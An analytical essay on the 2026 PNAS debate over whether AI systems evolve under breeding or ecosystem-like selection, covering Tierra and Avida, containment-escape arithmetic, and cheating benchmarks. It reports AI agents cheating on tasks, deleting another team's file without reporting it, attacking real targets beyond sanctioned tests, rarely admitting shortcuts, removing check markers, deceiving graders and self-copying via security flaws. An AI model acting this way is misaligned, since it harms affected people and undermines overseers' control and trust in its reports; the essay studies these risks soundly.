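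The exchange began in April with *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They distinguish two ways AI systems could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and favors whichever systems spread best. Müller and colleagues expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, "even in very simple systems".

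### What Tierra and Avida contribute to the warning

Part of the evidence for this comes from digital organisms. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the paper relies on the parasites, resistant hosts, hyper-parasites and cheats that evolved in Tierra. It also uses Avida, including experiments in which conflict between coevolving hosts and parasites drove the evolution of more complex functions.

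Tierra is good evidence that programs can evolve to exploit one another without anyone rewarding them for it, but it doesn't show that an ecosystem destroys every designed function. Tierra's programs kept copying themselves, and in the networked version Ray's sensory system lasted once it helped organisms find processor time. But many goals designed into AI systems, such as refusing harmful requests, have no obvious connection to how well a system copies itself, so an ecosystem would do nothing to preserve them.

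A person who can't choose which programs reproduce may still be able to set environmental rules that limit how the programs compete. In most Avida experiments, for example, each program's memory is kept separate from the others'.

### When imperfect containment fails

Müller and colleagues also argue that control over reproduction tends to undermine itself. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that allow escape. Antibiotics have this effect on bacteria, as Ofria's test did on Avida's organisms.

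Even if selection favors escape, nothing will escape unless a variant that can evade containment appears before the population dies out. Suppose 1,000 uncontrolled programs each make two copies and then stop, and one copy in 10,000 has a change that lets it evade containment completely.

| Share of copies that containment removes | Surviving copies per program | Copies made before the programs die out | Expected number of evaders |
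|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 | No limit, because the population grows | No limit |
| 55% | 0.9 | 20,000 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 4,000 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 0.1 | About 2,200 | 0.2 |

In this example, imperfect containment works if it removes well over half the copies and starts early. Starting with ten programs instead of 1,000 would leave a hundredth as many evaders in the last three rows. Barely adequate containment is dangerous because the population shrinks slowly and produces more variants in the meantime.

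The assumption that one copy in 10,000 is an evader suits blind mutation better than AI. Müller and colleagues note that AI systems could pass on what they learn, borrow code from other programs and reason about which changes would help them. If one copy in 100 could evade containment, even the scenario in the last row would produce about 22 evaders. These potential abilities are a better argument for very strict control than the comparison with antibiotics, because bacteria have to wait for a lucky mutation or pick up a resistance gene from nearby bacteria.

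### Selecting for ability and losing control

People could lose control of AI systems even if they choose which ones reproduce, as breeders do with animals. Farmers have selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which don't help the animals escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues argue that this closes the cognitive gap that lets people stay in charge.

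Animal breeders have a standard way to calculate such side effects. If two traits have a genetic correlation of r, selection that raises the first by one standard deviation changes the second by r standard deviations. If the correlation between ability and controllability were −0.2, ten generations that each raised ability by one standard deviation would lower controllability by two standard deviations, even if nobody intended it.

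A breeder can counteract this by also selecting for controllability. Ostrowski and colleagues removed the OR function from Avida populations by penalizing it, but the same method often failed with AND, which was harder to separate from EQU. AI developers may have a similar problem, since the skills that make an agent useful, such as getting around obstacles, may also help it get around restrictions. They also have no exact measure of controllability, whereas Avida can detect exactly which functions an organism performs.

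The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that AI systems don't become dangerous just by becoming more capable. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he later condensed into a commentary for *PNAS*, he points out that people have selected chess programs for greater ability for decades. The programs now play far better than any person and are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance would have to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

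That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings a wish to dominate. But chess is a poor test of the other half of the argument, because skill at chess gives a program no way to get past its operators, whereas skill at hacking does. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute describes recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets outside their tests, although they were told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. The systems didn't need a desire for dominance to do this. They were able to break the rules, and doing so may have looked like a way to finish the task.

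### Hendrycks on competition and Boudry on domestication

Müller and colleagues were partly responding to an earlier dispute. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that market competition already puts AI under natural selection. He argued that AI systems meet three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, the differences affect how many copies they leave, and offspring inherit them. Hendrycks predicted that companies and governments competing with rivals would adopt the most effective agents and hand over more decisions to them, and he expected these agents to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

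Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. For Boudry and Friederich, the deciding factor is who controls reproduction. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has regained that control. By this standard AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild.

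They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

They also deny that competition has to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators investigate accidents. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Hendrycks accepts that competition can make a technology safer.

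Everyone can see a plane crash, though, while a customer may never find out that an AI agent faked a test result. Competition favours what buyers and regulators can observe, so the aviation example is reassuring only to the extent that the tests for AI are good. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that regulators of nuclear reactors can concentrate on known faults such as loss of coolant, whereas general-purpose AI can fail in far more ways and even its makers don't fully understand how it works.

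### Many breeders with different aims

A company may control the models on its own servers, but anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Selection also continues after release. A developer may select for docility, while a platform selects for engagement and a criminal for skill at attacking computers.

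Boudry answers that selection by many people is still not blind. Thousands of breeders produced today's dogs and crops without a central plan. They wanted different things, so they produced many different breeds, and Boudry thinks a variety of selectors makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. If criminals breed AI for crime, the harm comes from the criminals' intentions.

This argument is convincing for traits that selectors disagree about, but much less so for traits that nearly all of them reward, perhaps without noticing. If flattery makes a model slightly more popular with hobbyists, companies and schools, having many selectors does nothing to stop flattery from spreading. Darwin described a related process, unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without planning to, by keeping the animals they like. Boudry and Friederich place unconscious selection between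 deliberate breeding and natural selection.

Boudry's answer also doesn't settle whether designed goals persist. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and a user removes the refusals and shares the result. People made every choice and nothing went feral, but that line of models has still lost the developer's goal. The goal lasts only if its designer, or someone who shares it, chooses which models are copied.

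### The Darwin Gödel Machine and agents that copy themselves

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of self-editing coding agents, as a step towards an ecosystem scenario, because its open-ended search improves the agents' ability to program and therefore to modify themselves. Boudry objects that success on two sets of coding problems, both chosen by people, largely determines which agents have offspring. None of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

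Boudry is right that people still control which agents reproduce. The agents write the variations, but the researchers wrote the rules for choosing parents. Boudry and Friederich consider control over selection more important than control over variation, and the Avida results support them, since rewards preserved EQU despite random mutation. But the agent that cheated a check by removing its markers evolved while people controlled selection, so that control doesn't settle whether people's goals will last.

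In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered Boudry's reply to their April paper in *PNAS*. In *Reply to Boudry*, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They accept that this self-copying did not result from evolution, but argue that it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

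Copying alone isn't enough for evolution. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without mutating, so they don't evolve. Feral AI would need to pass on differences and compete for many generations, and for now it would also rely on people to build and repair its hardware. The experiments weaken Boudry's case in one respect, because they suggest that an AI system that can copy itself onto other computers could become feral through a single accident, however carefully its developers had bred it until then.

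Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, but expects an arms race instead of a catastrophe. Computer viruses and the defences against them have developed side by side for decades, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites holds only while feral AI depends on people, as Tierra's parasites depended on their hosts. An AI that could maintain its own hardware would not need people, and Boudry mentions the large animals that human hunters wiped out as an example of what can happen then.

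### Failures too rare for a test to find

The July reply also argues that, as AI systems become more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour without understanding how they work inside, and that such tests can miss rare, catastrophic failures.

If a system fails once in 10,000 runs, a test of 125 runs has about a 1% chance of revealing the failure. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 runs. A million runs in actual use would produce about 100 failures.

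*What Does AI Want?*, by Boudry, agrees that this carries some risk but considers it normal. For thousands of years, breeders selected dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genetics. The history of breeding is less comforting than Boudry suggests. In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Farmers could discard such a variety after a few people fell ill. Selecting AI systems by the same method is much riskier if the first failure could be a disaster, or if the developer can't recall every copy.

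Boudry also argues that language models don't really deceive, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it misleads anyone. During development, however, misleading a grader can help a model spread, because training reinforces answers the grader scores highly and developers release models that do well on tests. False answers that fool the grader therefore become more common, whether or not the model has any interest in the outcome. Boudry replies that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception reduces a model's chances of spreading, but this applies only to deception the companies detect.

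### Do the newest models look domesticated?

Boudry cites improving scores on alignment tests as "domestication working as advertised". More recent evidence comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company that began publishing its safety tests on 1 December 2026. One test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

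| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These results would be expected if developers were breeding AI and some were selecting against cheating harder than others. Of the 20 models, the seven that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as its Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two of the fiercest competitors had the lowest rates, which also counts against any claim that competition between companies must already be producing models that cheat.

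But the test doesn't record what any developer selected for. A more capable model might cheat less because it can finish the task honestly. The models also differ in size and training data, and some may have detected that they were in a test. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private, which prevents developers from training on them, but a model could still detect that a situation looks artificial.

The worst results also pose a problem for Boudry's argument. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in more than half of their runs, and their developers released them anyway. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. Developers have the least control over the further reproduction of open-weight models. These models' high cheating rates don't show that users bred them to cheat, though, because Gray Swan's figures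 don't separate the effects of the original training from those of later changes.

Even the best models do worse on other tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on cybersecurity tests of five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five took banned shortcuts, and when questioned afterwards, they acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time. The AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, had not prompted any model to cheat. It used another AI model to look for cheating and warns that this monitor may have missed some cases.

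A new release does not always improve on the last. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Gray Swan tested a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the institute had switched off the filters meant to block attacks. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with steady domestication across all kinds of behaviour. Developers may be removing the kinds of cheating they test for while other kinds persist or become more common.

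To find out whether selection explains the low rates, a developer could train several copies of one model on the same tasks, penalise cheating in half of them, and compare all the copies on kinds of task not used in training. If only the penalised copies cheated less, selection against cheating would be the likely cause. If they improved only on familiar tasks, the developer would have selected models for passing a particular test.

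### Measuring whether a system can evolve

The two sides largely agree about the most dangerous case. Müller and colleagues want human approval before an AI system can deploy or host itself, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about how much further precautions should go. The July reply appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. But Boudry is open to regulating AI, and accepts that stronger precautions may make sense where a disaster would be irreversible.

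Rana and Singh (2026) try to make the distinction between breeding and ecosystems usable by regulators. Their letter *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, published in *PNAS* on 10 July, proposes checking each AI system for five properties. The table applies these checks to two existing systems.

| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Makes copies of itself | Yes | No, the surrounding system creates each new agent |
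| Passes changes on | Yes | Yes |
| Has a source of variation | Copying errors | Agents edit their own code |
| Is under selection | Competition for memory and processor time | Mainly scores on coding tasks |
| Can act on the outside world | No | Largely confined to a sandbox |

The combination of properties a system has matters more than the number. The most important combination is the ability to copy itself and to reach other computers. Tierra has four of the five properties but is harmless, because its programs can't do anything outside the simulator.

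Rana and Singh also list conditions for release. An AI system must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, developers must be able to revoke every variant, and the system must pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. A regulator could check most of these, but they are mainly yes-or-no rules rather than the measurable thresholds requested in the letter. It would be useful to estimate the average number of surviving copies that each unauthorised copy produces. If that number is above one, the population grows, as in the first row of the containment table.

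Their most useful proposal for preserving designed goals is a record of ancestry that covers each system's prompts, memories, tools and changes to its model. Developers could use this record to find the step at which an intended behaviour disappeared, as Ostrowski did for functions in Avida. They would also have to measure the behaviour at each step, preferably in real use, much as Ofria ended up measuring copying speed in the population itself.
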